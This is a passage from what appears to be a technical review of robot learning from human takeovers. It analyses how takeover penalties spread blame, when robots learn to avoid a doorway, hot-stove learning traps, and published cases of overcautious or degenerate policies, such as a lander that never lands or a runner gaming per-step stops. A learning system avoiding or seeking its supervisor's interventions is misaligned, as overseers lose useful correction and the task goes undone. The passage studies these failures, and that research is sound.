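If the robot has often passed through the doorway without a takeover, the log also contains good labels for it. Spencer and colleagues first set out to minimize the number of labels that the scores violate. Under that objective, 99 safe passages would outweigh one early takeover. They then replaced the count with the hinge losses, which are easier to optimize and allowed them to prove guarantees. With these losses, when the same step has both labels, the combined loss is smallest at a score of B, whether the labels split 99 to 1 or 1 to 99. In practice the proportions do matter, because the scores of different steps share the same weights and can't all reach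 their ideal values, but one early takeover can still count for more than it would in a simple vote.

### Leaving the steps out

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, also distrust the steps before a takeover, but they remove them from training instead of penalizing them. Their system, Sirius, learns by weighted imitation. For each logged step, the loss is

−w log π(a | s)

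where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the logged action and w is the weight of the step. Training makes the logged actions more likely, especially those with large weights. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes takeovers in Sirius as both corrections to learn from and evidence of how far the human trusts the robot.

The weight of each kind of step is its target share of the training data divided by its actual share. The target is half for human corrections, the original share for demonstrations, and zero for the steps just before a takeover. The robot's other steps make up the rest. The table shows the result for an invented log.

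| Kind of step | Share of the log | Share after weighting | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Human corrections during takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot steps just before a takeover | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot steps | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |

A penalty lowers the value of a step, and the critic then lowers the value of the steps that led to it. A step with zero weight adds nothing to the loss, so it doesn't push the policy towards or away from the action. There is also no value function to pass blame to earlier steps.

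Liu and colleagues compared both approaches on the same data. They trained a method that learns values, giving it −0.25 for each step just before a takeover, +0.25 for each human correction and +1 for completing the task. It did worse than Sirius, but the penalty may not be the reason, because the method differed in other ways too. They think useful values were hard to learn from their data, in which every run eventually succeeded because a human was there to help.

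Sirius also uses a 15-step window, but for a different reason. Liu and colleagues observed that their operator took about two seconds on average to react, roughly the time the robot takes for 15 actions. Like the 1.5-second allowance that Sa and colleagues make, this window suits only reactive takeovers, but the operator could also step in when the robot merely looked likely to do badly.

This does little damage at the doorway. The early takeover removes steps 7 to 21 from the training data, but the supervisor's driving through the doorway stays in with a high weight, and so do any demonstrations of the whole route. The later takeover removes steps 19 to 33, so the policy doesn't copy the start of the bad turn. This also removes a harmless passage through the doorway, but the demonstrations can make up for that.

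Leaving steps out can still bias the policy, because imitation learning copies how often each action follows a given state, and takeovers remove some actions more than others. Suppose that just before the doorway the robot goes forward in 80 runs out of 100 and stops in the other 20. If the nervous supervisor takes over after half of the forward moves, 40 of them are left out. Going forward then makes up 40 of the remaining 60 examples, or 67 percent instead of 80. If the supervisor took over after every forward move, the robot's own data for that state would contain only stops.

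Demonstrations limit this effect because they keep showing the robot going forward. A supervisor would probably also take over from a robot that stood still for long, which would remove some of the stops. But a policy that learned mostly from its own uninterrupted runs could become hesitant without receiving a penalty.

### Labels for steps that never happened

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) extends the takeover forwards in time. Its program predicts where a simulated car would go over the next ten steps, or one second, if it kept repeating its current action. The program shows this path to the supervisor, who can take over as soon as the path looks dangerous. This encourages supervisors to take over before the car is in danger.

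Each takeover produces a set of comparisons. The rule assumes that the supervisor prefers the human's action to the robot's, both in the current state and in each of the next L predicted states. For each comparison the loss is

−log σ(β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s))

where a⁺ is the human's action and a⁻ is the robot's. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which Cai and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly a difference counts. Training on this loss makes the human's action more likely relative to the robot's in that state. The policy also imitates the human's actions directly.

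This rule ranks actions within a state but doesn't rate the state itself or label the steps before the takeover. Whether it causes problems at the doorway depends mainly on what the supervisor does after taking over.

At step 22 the robot is driving straight. The display predicts its path by repeating its current action, so it shows a straight path through the doorway and not the bad turn. Seeing a safe path might persuade the nervous supervisor to wait. If the supervisor takes over anyway and also drives straight, the two actions are almost the same, so the policy learns very little from comparing them. If the supervisor brakes, the policy learns to brake in the doorway and in the next few states. It could then get stuck there, although it hasn't learned to avoid the approach.

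At step 34 the robot is already turning, and the predicted path curves towards the shelf. The comparisons train the policy to steer away from the shelf at that point and along the rest of the path. Steps 31 to 33, where the turn begins, get no label, so a late takeover teaches the robot to correct the turn but not to avoid starting it.

### How far forward the labels should reach

A larger L lets the labels cover more of the dangerous states ahead, but the human's action may no longer be right for the states it is attached to. For example, a sharp left that clears the shelf now could send the robot into the opposite wall a second later.

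Cai and colleagues support this with a bound on how much worse the trained policy can be than the human. For a small enough β, the gap is at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε is the remaining training error, δ_pref measures how far the labels differ from those the human would have given in the predicted states, and δ_dist measures how far the labelled states differ from the states the policy actually visits.

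L doesn't appear in the bound, but Cai and colleagues argue that a larger L raises δ_pref, because the copied action gets older, and lowers δ_dist, because the labels cover more of the robot's likely path. The claim about δ_pref is convincing, but the one about δ_dist is only plausible, since labelling more states near takeovers doesn't necessarily make the labelled states resemble those the policy usually visits.

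Their driving experiments fit the argument. The success rate rose as L went from 2 to 4, then levelled off and eventually fell. Four steps is only 0.4 seconds. Cai and colleagues also used 4 for a simulated robot wiping a table, but 6 for one fitting a ring over a peg, so the best L may depend on the task.

Under the bound, a label counts as correct if the human would have chosen the same action in the predicted state, even if the takeover was unnecessary. If the nervous supervisor brakes needlessly in the doorway, and would brake needlessly four steps later, the labels are correct by this measure, but they would train the policy to match an overcautious human.

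### How blame spreads to similar states

The examples so far have treated each state as having its own entry in a table. Real systems use networks or formulas that share the same weights across all states, so a label for one state also changes the outputs for others.

This is easiest to see in Spencer and colleagues' car, because its score is a weighted sum of a few features, such as whether the planned manoeuvre crosses a boundary, how sharply it curves, how far it stays from the nearest obstacle and how far it strays from the reference path. None of these features identifies a particular doorway. If an early takeover labels the entrance as bad, training can raise the entrance's score only by changing the weights, for example by penalising closeness to obstacles more heavily. Every other narrow gap then gets a higher, and therefore worse, score too, including gaps where nobody has taken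 over.

The loss determines the size of the effect. Suppose a step has features f and a bad label, but its score is still below the threshold. One training update adds ηf to the weights, where η is a small step size. This changes the score of any other step, with features g, by η(f · g). The product f · g multiplies the two steps' features pair by pair and adds the results, so it is large when the same features are large in both. Steps similar to the blamed one therefore receive much of its blame.

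Deep networks do something similar, but the affected states are harder to predict. Luo and colleagues' robot arm worked from camera images, which a network trained on ordinary photographs first converted into features. If such a network produces similar features for two doorways, they will tend to get similar values, even if only one has a shelf behind it. Approval spreads the same way, so many safe passages through other doorways could offset some of the blame.

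Lowered estimates can also spread between similar states and then pass back to earlier steps. Suppose the nervous supervisor has taken over only at the first of two similar doorways. The network lowers its estimate for the second one too. When the critic next updates the steps that lead to the second doorway, this lowered estimate reduces their estimates as well. The robot can then learn to avoid the approach to a doorway where it has never been interrupted.

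Researchers who find that a robot avoids a doorway can work out how the blame got there. They can use the training log to find the steps that the rule labelled directly. They can also retrain the critic on the same log with γ = 0, which switches off the backward updates. Any blame that disappears from earlier steps probably came through those updates. To test whether blame spreads between similar states, they can check the critic's values for a doorway that looks the same but is not in the log. In a small enough simulation, they can rule out this kind of spreading by giving each state its own entry in a table.

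## When avoidance becomes the best learned policy, and why it lasts

A robot can learn to associate a doorway with penalties and still go through it, if the reward on the other side outweighs them. Whether it avoids the doorway depends on how often the supervisor takes over there, how large the penalty is, and how large the reward is for finishing the task.

### The doorway in numbers

Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, a collision or a takeover is worth −10, and staying in the room is worth 0. The supervisor uses an emergency stop, so a run with a takeover never reaches the goal. Later rewards count in full to keep the arithmetic simple.

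In 100 passes through the doorway, the robot would hit the shelf twice if nobody stepped in. The nervous supervisor stops 20 of the 100 passes, including those two. Without a supervisor, entering the doorway would be worth

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78

But the robot learns from the runs as they happened, with 80 successes and 20 takeovers. In its data, entering is worth

0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 10 = −1.20

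The robot therefore learns to stay in the room, although 18 of the 20 takeovers stopped passes that would have succeeded. Each of those 18 removes a reward of 1 and adds a penalty of 10, so together they lower the average by 18 × 11/100 = 1.98. The two necessary takeovers don't change the average, because each carries the same penalty as the collision it prevented.

With these rewards, staying in the room is the best policy, and a better algorithm would only find it sooner. The problem is the reward, which penalizes a needless takeover as if it were a collision.

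Even if the supervisor drives the robot to the goal and the robot still collects its reward, entering is worth 1 − 2 = −1, which is still less than 0.

### The break-even takeover rate

Let R be the reward for the goal, C the penalty for a takeover and q the share of entries that the supervisor stops. Entering has a learned value of

(1 − q)R − qC

This is positive only if q is below R/(R + C). With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, the break-even rate is 1/11, or about 9 percent. The nervous supervisor stops 20 percent of entries, more than twice the break-even rate. At that takeover rate, the robot would go in only if the penalty were below 4.

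If the robot can get any reward without using the doorway, the break-even rate is even lower. With a long detour worth 0.5, it is 0.5/11, or about 4.5 percent. Avoiding the doorway would then do less damage, because the robot could still reach the goal.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses the same calculation to test reward functions for self-driving cars. It compares a car that stays parked, one that completes its trip and one that crashes halfway. For each reward function, it finds the probability of success at which driving and staying parked are worth the same. For the doorway, that probability is 10/11.

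Most of the published reward functions had the opposite fault from the doorway example. Of the nine that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash a higher score than staying parked. Even the most cautious of the nine would have scored driving above staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenage driver, by the paper's rough estimate.

One argument for such lenient rewards is that a heavy collision penalty could trap the car in a "conservative local optimum of not moving". The algorithm would correctly learn that its current driving is too dangerous, so the car would stop driving and never improve. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves.

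This makes sense for collisions, because better driving reduces them. It would not work for a supervisor who stops 20 percent of entries however well the robot drives. The robot would use the doorway until the penalty rose above 4, then abandon it.

### When the task itself earns nothing

Luo and colleagues' rule gives no reward for the task, only a penalty of 1 for each takeover, so R = 0 and the break-even rate is also 0. If the supervisor stops a share q of entries, entering is worth −q and staying in the room is worth 0. Even one takeover in a thousand passes makes staying the better choice. A neural network might not detect such a small difference, but nothing in the reward favours the doorway.

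This assumes that nobody interrupts a robot that stays in the room. The simulated supervisor in Luo and colleagues' study also tends to step in when the robot wastes time, and so did the people Teegavarapu and colleagues observed.

Suppose the nervous supervisor loses patience and takes over in a quarter of the runs in which the robot stays in the room. The average penalty is then 0.25 for staying and 0.20 for entering the doorway, so the robot enters. Without a task reward, the robot learns to use the doorway only if staying out of it leads to more takeovers than entering it. This may help explain why the rule can teach a robot arm to insert a peg but could fail with a supervisor who watches only for collisions and so has no reason to stop a robot that is standing still.

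### A limit on how much the robot can lose

The doorway example involves a single decision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proves a more general result for a method called SAILR. The supervisor in SAILR is a program that steps in when the robot's proposed action is riskier than a backup policy's action by more than a set margin. For training purposes, the run ends at that point with a penalty of 1. At every other step, the robot earns a task reward between 0 and 1.

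They compare the learned policy, π̂, with any other policy, π\*, called the comparator. For the doorway, this could be a good driver who goes straight through. The loss from using the learned policy instead has an upper limit:

V(π\*) − V(π̂) ≤ [2/(1 − γ)] · P(π\*) + ε

The terms are:

- V(π\*) and V(π̂) are the values of the two policies when no supervisor is present.
- P(π\*) is the chance that the supervisor would interrupt the comparator during a run, with later interruptions counting for less.
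- 1/(1 − γ) is the most that any policy could earn, because a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).
- ε is the optimisation error, the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the best possible score in training, where takeovers carry a penalty.

The proof compares training scores with values in the real task. An interruption lowers the comparator's training score by the penalty of 1 plus, at most, all the reward it could still have earned. This total is at most 2/(1 − γ), so the comparator's training score is below its real value by at most that amount times P(π\*). The learned policy's training score is at least the comparator's minus the error ε. Its real value is at least as high as its training score, because interruptions can only lower the score.

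A robot can have a small ε and still do its task badly. A robot that has learned perfectly to stay in the room has an ε of 0, because staying there is the best policy under the training rewards. Its whole loss is therefore at most the interruption term.

No policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), and the bound allows that much loss once P(π\*) reaches one half, so from there on it is uninformative. If rewards are rare, it becomes uninformative at a much lower P(π\*). The robot at the doorway can earn only a single reward of 1, so it can't lose more than 1 by staying in the room. But with γ = 0.99 and a 20 percent chance of interruption, the bound allows a loss of up to 40. It would be informative only if the supervisor interrupted the good driver in fewer than 0.5 percent of runs.

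The same proof gives a tighter limit with the numbers from the doorway, and the proof also holds for a supervisor who steps in at random. An interruption lowers a good driver's return by at most 11, which is the penalty of 10 plus the lost reward of 1. Without discounting, the loss is therefore at most 11 × P(π\*). This limit is below 1 only if the chance of interruption is below 1/11, which is again the break-even rate.

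The bound is an upper limit, so a large value doesn't prove the robot will do badly. It is useful whenever there is a good policy that the supervisor never interrupts. If the room had a second, wider door that didn't worry the supervisor, P(π\*) would be 0 for a driver who used it, so a well-trained robot would do about as well as that driver. With one door, the bound guarantees only that the robot will do about as well as one that never leaves the room.

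Wagener and colleagues also prove that the best policy in training never triggers a takeover, provided the robot always has an action the supervisor accepts. Their supervisor responds the same way every time, so this is the doorway example with a takeover rate of 100 percent. If the robot can reach a place where every action triggers a takeover, it may still go there to collect a reward before the takeover. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 now outweighs a guaranteed penalty of 10 that comes 230 steps later.

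### How many policies avoid takeovers

If a supervisor steps in only for good reason, the interruption term disappears for a good driver. Even then, the takeovers may not be enough to teach the task, and Pronovost and colleagues use a geometric argument to explain why.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. One policy might spend 90 percent of its time crossing the room and 10 percent in the doorway, and another might spend all its time in the room. Any weighted average of two such sets of frequencies is also possible, because some policy that chooses partly at random will produce it. With finitely many states and actions, the possible sets of frequencies form a polytope, a flat-sided solid that usually has many more than three dimensions.

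The takeover rate is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so it changes at a constant rate in any given direction across the solid. Its minimum must therefore be at a corner, along an edge or over a whole flat side. Pronovost and colleagues call this region the *minimal-intervention face*. Every policy on it has the same takeover rate, so the penalty alone does not favor any of them over the others.

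In symbols, the frequency of action a in state s under policy π is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The sum runs over all time steps t, and the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. If φ(s, a) is the chance of a takeover after action a in state s, the takeover rate is

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

where the sum is over all states and actions. If D is the set of all possible d, the minimal-intervention face is

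D_min = argmin I(d), for d in D

which means all the members of D with the lowest takeover rate.

The size of the face depends on which actions the supervisor objects to. Only the best policy is left if the supervisor objects to every action except the best one, but a huge number of policies remain if the supervisor objects to a single action in a single state.

In the doorway example, if the supervisor stops only the bad turn, the face of optimal policies is large. It includes the policy that goes through and turns properly, but also the policies that wait in the room or drive in circles. The nervous supervisor removes the good policy from the face, because entering the doorway always carries some chance of a takeover, unlike staying in the room.

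Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies on the face. A small gap means it hardly matters which of these policies training finds, but it doesn't mean any of them is good. With a nervous supervisor, every policy left on the face stays in the room and earns 0, so the gap is 0 and the supervisor counts as perfectly informative.

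When many policies remain, the learning algorithm still has to pick one. The algorithm that Luo and colleagues used adds a bonus for unpredictable actions, which encourages the robot to explore. Pronovost and colleagues prove that when this bonus is given very little weight, the algorithm picks the policy on the face that collects the most bonus.

The entropy bonus can discourage the robot from entering narrow places even when the supervisor is sensible. Suppose the robot can choose freely among eight actions in the open room, but in the doorway only two actions keep it clear of the frame. The largest possible bonus per step is log 8, or about 2.08, in the room and log 2, or about 0.69, in the doorway. The robot loses some of the bonus by going through and gains nothing for reaching the goal.

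Choosing among the policies in a different way would not solve this in general. Pronovost and colleagues prove that for any fixed choice from a face with more than one member, another member would be better on some task. Some information about the task has to come from elsewhere, and in their method, RIFT, it comes from the prior policy.

### When better driving does not help

As the robot gets better at turning, reactive takeovers stop counting against the doorway, but anticipatory ones still do. The table compares two supervisors. The first stops only the passes that would end in a collision. The second is the nervous supervisor, who stops 20 in every 100 passes, including all the dangerous ones. The rewards are the same as before.

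| Collisions per 100 passes if nobody steps in | True value of entering | Learned value with a supervisor who stops only these passes | Learned value with the nervous supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −1.20 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −1.20 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.78 | −1.20 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.20 |

At 10 collisions in 100 passes, the robot should stay in the room until it can turn better. With no collisions, entering has a value of 1, but the nervous supervisor's takeovers still make it look worse than staying. That changes only if the supervisor relaxes enough for the takeover rate to fall below 9 percent.

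Pronovost and colleagues consider takeovers that depend only on the state. They find that, to a first approximation, a small penalty of this kind brings the policy closer to an expert's if the robot spends more time than the expert in the states where takeovers happen. A penalty would help a robot that lingers in the doorway. But if the expert always goes through and the robot does so in only half its runs, the penalty moves the robot further from the expert.

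### Why an avoided doorway stays avoided

Once the robot stays in the room, it collects no new evidence about the doorway.

In research on organisations, Denrell and March (2001) described the same problem in people and firms. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, they called it the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on a cold one afterwards. Learners repeat what has worked and drop what has not, so they tend to reject options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or unfamiliar ones.

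The effect occurs because the robot corrects its estimate of the doorway's value by going in. It keeps going in when the estimate is too high, so that error gets corrected, but when the estimate is too low it stays away and the error remains.

Bad luck alone can teach a robot to avoid a doorway. Suppose a calmer supervisor stops only 5 percent of entries, chosen at random. Entering is then worth 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 on average, so the robot should go in. But a single takeover in the first ten passes makes the robot's average negative, because at most nine successes came before it and the penalty is 10. The chance of at least one such takeover is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If each robot stops entering as soon as its average is negative, about two in five will give up a doorway that is worth using.

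The bias can appear even if the robot still visits the state sometimes. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example in which an option's reward averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Each learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The learners' final averages have a mean of −0.141, and about 59 percent of them are negative. A bad start carries more weight in the final average because fewer later results dilute it.

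Allowing for small samples removes only part of the bias. Denrell shows that ideal Bayesian learners, who do allow for how little data they have, are right on average. But when they sample more after good results, most of them still underestimate the payoff, at least when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed. The bias fades if sampling continues for long enough, which can't happen if the robot never returns to the state it avoids.

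With the supervisor who stops 20 percent of entries, more passes would only confirm the low estimate, since the true value is −1.20. The hot stove effect matters once the supervisor relaxes or leaves, because the robot would have to enter the doorway to discover the change.

Old data can delay the recovery further. Luo and colleagues add every recorded step to the training data, so the early takeovers stay in it. If 20 of the log's 100 entries are takeovers, the robot needs more than 120 further passes without a takeover to bring the rate below 1/11, but the learned policy no longer produces these passes.

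How often the robot still tries the doorway depends on how much its algorithm explores. In the kind of algorithm Luo and colleagues used, the odds of choosing one action over another are e^(Δ/α), where Δ is the difference in value and α is the weight of the bonus for unpredictability. Staying in the room is worth 1.2 more than entering the doorway. If α is 0.5, a robot at the threshold still enters about once in 12 decisions. If α is 0.1, it enters about once in 160,000 decisions, or once every four and a half hours at ten decisions a second.

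Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning, which leads to more exploration, reduces the bias against options that start badly but also makes learners persist longer with options that really are bad. If the shelf beyond the doorway were impossible to avoid, a robot that kept trying the doorway for longer would hit the shelf more often.

The supervisor's distrust can persist in the same way. According to *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, people who wrongly distrust others avoid them and so never learn that they were wrong. A supervisor who distrusts the robot at the doorway needs to see it pass safely many times before relaxing, but sees no passes if the robot stays in the room.

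### Learning traps without bad luck

In the classic hot stove effect, payoffs vary by chance and the learner has an unlucky start. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, study a wider class of *learning traps*, in which a false belief persists despite long experience. They found that people also fall into a trap by paying attention to too few features.

In the task, described in slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025), participants repeatedly decide whether to open a package. They lose 1 for opening a blue, square package, gain 1 for opening any other, and get 0 for leaving a package closed. The payoffs are fixed, so opening one package of each type would be enough to learn the rule.

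When participants saw the result only for packages they opened, they tended to attend to one feature. Someone who concludes that blue packages are bad will leave them all closed, and so never discover that round blue ones are good. If the four combinations of colour and shape are equally common, this person earns an average of 0.50 per package, compared with 0.75 for someone who knows the whole rule. Participants tended to attend to both features when they also saw the results for packages they left closed.

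When a robot's avoidance spreads from one doorway to similar ones, it could last for the same reason. If takeovers happen only at narrow doorways with a shelf behind them, a robot that avoids all narrow doorways never gets the experience it needs to learn that those without a shelf are harmless. The human experiments make this plausible, but they can't show how often it happens in robots, whose networks may respond to different features than people do.

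Exploration can break this kind of trap. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that young children explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap and learned the task's true structure better, even though exploring could lose them rewards. But the task gave the children accurate feedback about what they tried. When a robot explores a doorway under a nervous supervisor, the supervisor takes over more often, and the same training rule treats each takeover as further evidence against going in.

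## Documented cases of overcautious and degenerate policies

Pronovost and colleagues used RLIF, a rule from Luo and colleagues, to train a simulated moon lander, which stayed away from the ground. This is the clearest published case of a policy that avoids takeovers by giving up its task.

### A lander that stays off the ground

To design the programmed supervisor, the researchers trained an expert policy on the task's true reward and recorded how it flew. They looked for regions of speed and position that the expert never entered, then had the supervisor stop the learner whenever it entered one. They wrote three such rules, including the one against fast descents near the ground, and also tried combining them.

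A careful pilot could land under any of these rules without being stopped, but the RLIF policies stayed away from the ground even when the researchers tested them with the supervisor switched off. Two policies trained under the rule against fast descents also flew differently from each other, as expected when many policies avoid stops equally well.

The avoidance came from the reward, which gave hovering and landing the same score of zero, and not from early takeovers.

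In a second set of experiments, the researchers moved the boundary of the stop region so that it overlapped partly, then fully, with states the expert passes through while descending. This supervisor is much more like the nervous one at the doorway, since it stops descents that a good pilot makes safely, always in the same part of the flight. The RLIF policies again stayed away from the ground to avoid the stops. This was overcautious here too, since policies trained with RIFT learned to descend more slowly than the expert, which showed that landing was still possible.

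But the overlap experiments don't show that unnecessary stops made the problem worse. RLIF already avoided the ground when there was no overlap, so it had no successful landings to lose. A better test would start from a policy that lands under a sensible supervisor, then check whether it still lands under an overcautious one.

The comparison also puts RLIF at some disadvantage. Luo and colleagues let the person drive after a takeover and train on those steps too, while the lander experiment provided only the stops. And Pronovost and colleagues were testing RLIF as a baseline for their own method.

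They also trained Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose task is to run forwards fast. This time, the supervisor stopped the runner when an action was worse than the best available one by more than a set margin. The RLIF runner bounced up and down and moved forward slowly. It had probably found a gait that was poor overall but never bad enough at any single step to trigger a stop. This policy is degenerate but not overcautious, because the runner wasn't avoiding any particular place. The cause was again a supervisor whose stops left too much of the runner's behavior undecided. RLIF generally did better with smaller margins, which rule out more of the poor actions.

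### Stops that come late

Pronovost and colleagues also tested stops that come a fixed number of steps after the action that triggered them. The table gives RLIF's success rate with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Delay in steps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 ± 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.46 ± 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.27 ± 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.44 ± 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.39 ± 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.35 ± 0.27 |
| 32 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
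| 64 | 0.02 ± 0.03 |

The intervals for delays of 4 to 20 steps overlap so much that their order means little. The collapse at 32 steps is unmistakable.

When a human stops the policy late, the penalty falls on whatever the policy is doing by then. With a discount of 0.99, a mistake made 32 steps before the stop receives about 72 percent of the penalty along a fixed path, and each harmless step in between receives more.

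The way the test handled delayed stops may have made this worse. If a run ended before the delay had passed, the supervisor applied the stop to the run's last step. In a successful run, that step completes the task, so a single bad action shortly before it would lead to a penalty for finishing. The paper gives only success rates for this test, so it's unclear whether the late stops taught the policies to avoid finishing or simply kept them from learning the task.

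### Stops that come at random

A supervisor can also make mistakes that don't depend on where the robot is. Pronovost and colleagues ran one test in which the supervisor sometimes stopped a run for no reason, and another in which it sometimes let a bad action pass. For false stops, the error level in the table is the chance that a run of typical length contains at least one. For missed stops, it is the chance of missing any given bad action.

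| Error level | Success rate with false stops | Success rate with missed stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 ± 0.18 | 0.66 ± 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 ± 0.23 | 0.63 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 ± 0.21 | 0.58 ± 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 ± 0.14 | 0.56 ± 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 ± 0.15 | 0.31 ± 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 ± 0.14 | 0.45 ± 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 ± 0.20 | 0.53 ± 0.17 |
| 0.98 | 0.43 ± 0.19 | 0.34 ± 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 ± 0.24 | 0.20 ± 0.19 |

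False stops have no clear effect on RLIF. Even when 99 percent of typical runs would contain one, RLIF succeeded about as often as with none, within the wide margins of error. The table may be unreliable, however, because the averages in its first four rows are identical in both columns although most of the intervals differ. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

A short calculation suggests why random false stops might do little harm. Suppose the supervisor stops every bad action and also stops each acceptable one with probability p. A bad action then costs 1 and an acceptable one costs p on average, so the expected reward for a step is

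−p − (1 − p)b

where b is 1 for a bad action and 0 for an acceptable one. The first term is the same in every state, as with the unnecessary takeovers of Luo and colleagues' simulated supervisor, and the second only shrinks the difference between bad and acceptable actions. If a typical run lasts 300 steps, a 99 percent chance of a false stop per run means that p is about 0.015, and the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.985. Missing 99 percent of bad actions shrinks it to 0.01, which may be why missed stops seem to hurt more at the bottom of the table.

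False stops would do much more damage if they all came in one place than if the same number were spread out at random. Suppose the supervisor stops 20 percent of the robot's 40-step runs for no reason. If the stops fall at random, each step carries a risk of about 0.6 percent, so going through the doorway is no riskier than staying in the room. If they all fall in the doorway, entering it carries a 20 percent risk and staying in the room carries none.

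Random stops may even encourage a policy to finish the task, because a lander risks a false stop for as long as it hovers, and landing ends that risk. Crashing also ends it, so this works only if the supervisor reliably stops the lander before it crashes.

The experiments fit this argument but don't test it, because Pronovost and colleagues did not compare random stops with an equal number tied to one place. Each random stop also ends a run, so the learner gets less data about what comes later, an effect the calculation leaves out. The researchers say this is why RIFT's success rate fell from 0.99 to 0.61 at the highest level of false stops.

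### Avoidance without a penalty

When Pronovost and colleagues set the takeover penalty to zero, the lander still learned to avoid stops, because the training program recorded each one as a true end of the run. If the program had recorded the same stops as breaks in the data, the policy would have had no reason to change, so the supervisor's timing can't be the whole explanation.

When stops are recorded as true ends, the robot may learn to avoid them or to seek them, depending on the reward it expects from the rest of the run. Suppose it receives 0.1 at every step and the discount is 0.99. The rest of a long run is then worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, and a stop takes that away. If the robot instead receives −0.1 at every step, perhaps as a penalty for using energy, the same stop lets it avoid a loss of 10. It would then learn to go where the supervisor is likely to press the button, unless the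 penalty for a stop were larger than 10.

### Larger penalties and slower runners

The lander experiments gave no reward for the task itself, but Wagener and colleagues kept a task reward and varied the size of the penalty. Their robot, also Half Cheetah, earned reward for its forward speed. A state counted as unsafe if one particular part of the robot's body was below a height of 0.4 or above 1.0.

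Two automatic supervisors oversaw the robot, and both stepped in before it had left the safe range. The simpler one predicted the next step and intervened if the robot's height would leave a range of 0.4 to 0.9. It therefore treated the top sixth of the safe range as forbidden, although the robot could pass through those heights without harm. The other planned 16 steps ahead.

With both supervisors, policies trained with larger penalties were safer but earned lower return after training, when the supervisor was gone. They also learned to be safe sooner. This trade-off is expected and doesn't by itself show overcaution. The sweep can't show whether a slower runner is avoiding heights that are risky for it or the harmless band between 0.9 and 1.0.

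Anticipatory interventions didn't ruin task performance here. At the standard penalty of 0.1, the policies earned about as much reward as those trained with constrained policy optimization, an established method for learning under safety limits. The task reward probably explains much of the difference from the lander, since a runner that stood still to avoid interventions would earn almost no reward.

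The simpler supervisor produced a policy that was not cautious enough. The robot never left the safe range during training but consistently behaved unsafely once interventions stopped. Wagener and colleagues think this probably happened because every available action in some states triggered an intervention. No action in those states appeared safe in the training data, so the robot couldn't learn one.

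### An over-eager supervisor on a driving course

Spencer and colleagues directly tested what happens when a supervisor takes over too readily. In a driving simulator, a program scored the car's planned manoeuvres and took over when the score was worse than a threshold. The researchers varied this threshold from very strict to very lenient and measured the learned policy after 200 steps.

A threshold between the strict and lenient ones gave the best results. The strict supervisor did much of the driving itself, so training used more expert samples and the car seldom got into the varied situations it could have learned from. The lenient supervisor gave too little feedback to learn from. The paper doesn't report that any of the cars learned to avoid part of the course.

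This result counts somewhat against the idea that early takeovers always lead to avoidance, because the training rule marked 15 steps before each takeover as bad. But the test was poorly suited to detecting the effect. Each of the car's manoeuvres covered about three metres, so it had no option like staying in the room. The supervisor was strict everywhere, so its takeovers weren't concentrated in one place, and its driving gave the car good examples to copy. The researchers also measured the average error of the car's choices, which would not distinguish a car that avoids a narrow gap from one that drives badly in general.

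In another test, Spencer and colleagues used an inconsistent supervisor, a neural network that often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike, as a novice might. Their method and HG-DAgger both stopped improving at a mediocre level. HG-DAgger ignores the steps before a takeover, so blaming those steps can't be the only reason performance stalled.

### Danger zones around catastrophes

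Marking the states before trouble predates most of this work. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes a method to stop game-playing agents from repeating disasters they had forgotten about. There was no human supervisor. Whenever the agent reached a catastrophe, such as losing a life, the program labelled the last k steps as dangerous and the earlier steps as safe. It used these labels to train a second network, the *fear model*, to estimate how likely a state was to be dangerous. The agent then received a penalty of λF(s) for entering a state s, where F(s) is the fear model's estimate and λ sets the size of the penalty.

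Lipton and colleagues found that a wider zone could help. On Cart-Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, they first tried a short zone. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. They settled on a zone of 20 steps, which gave the agent time to recover.

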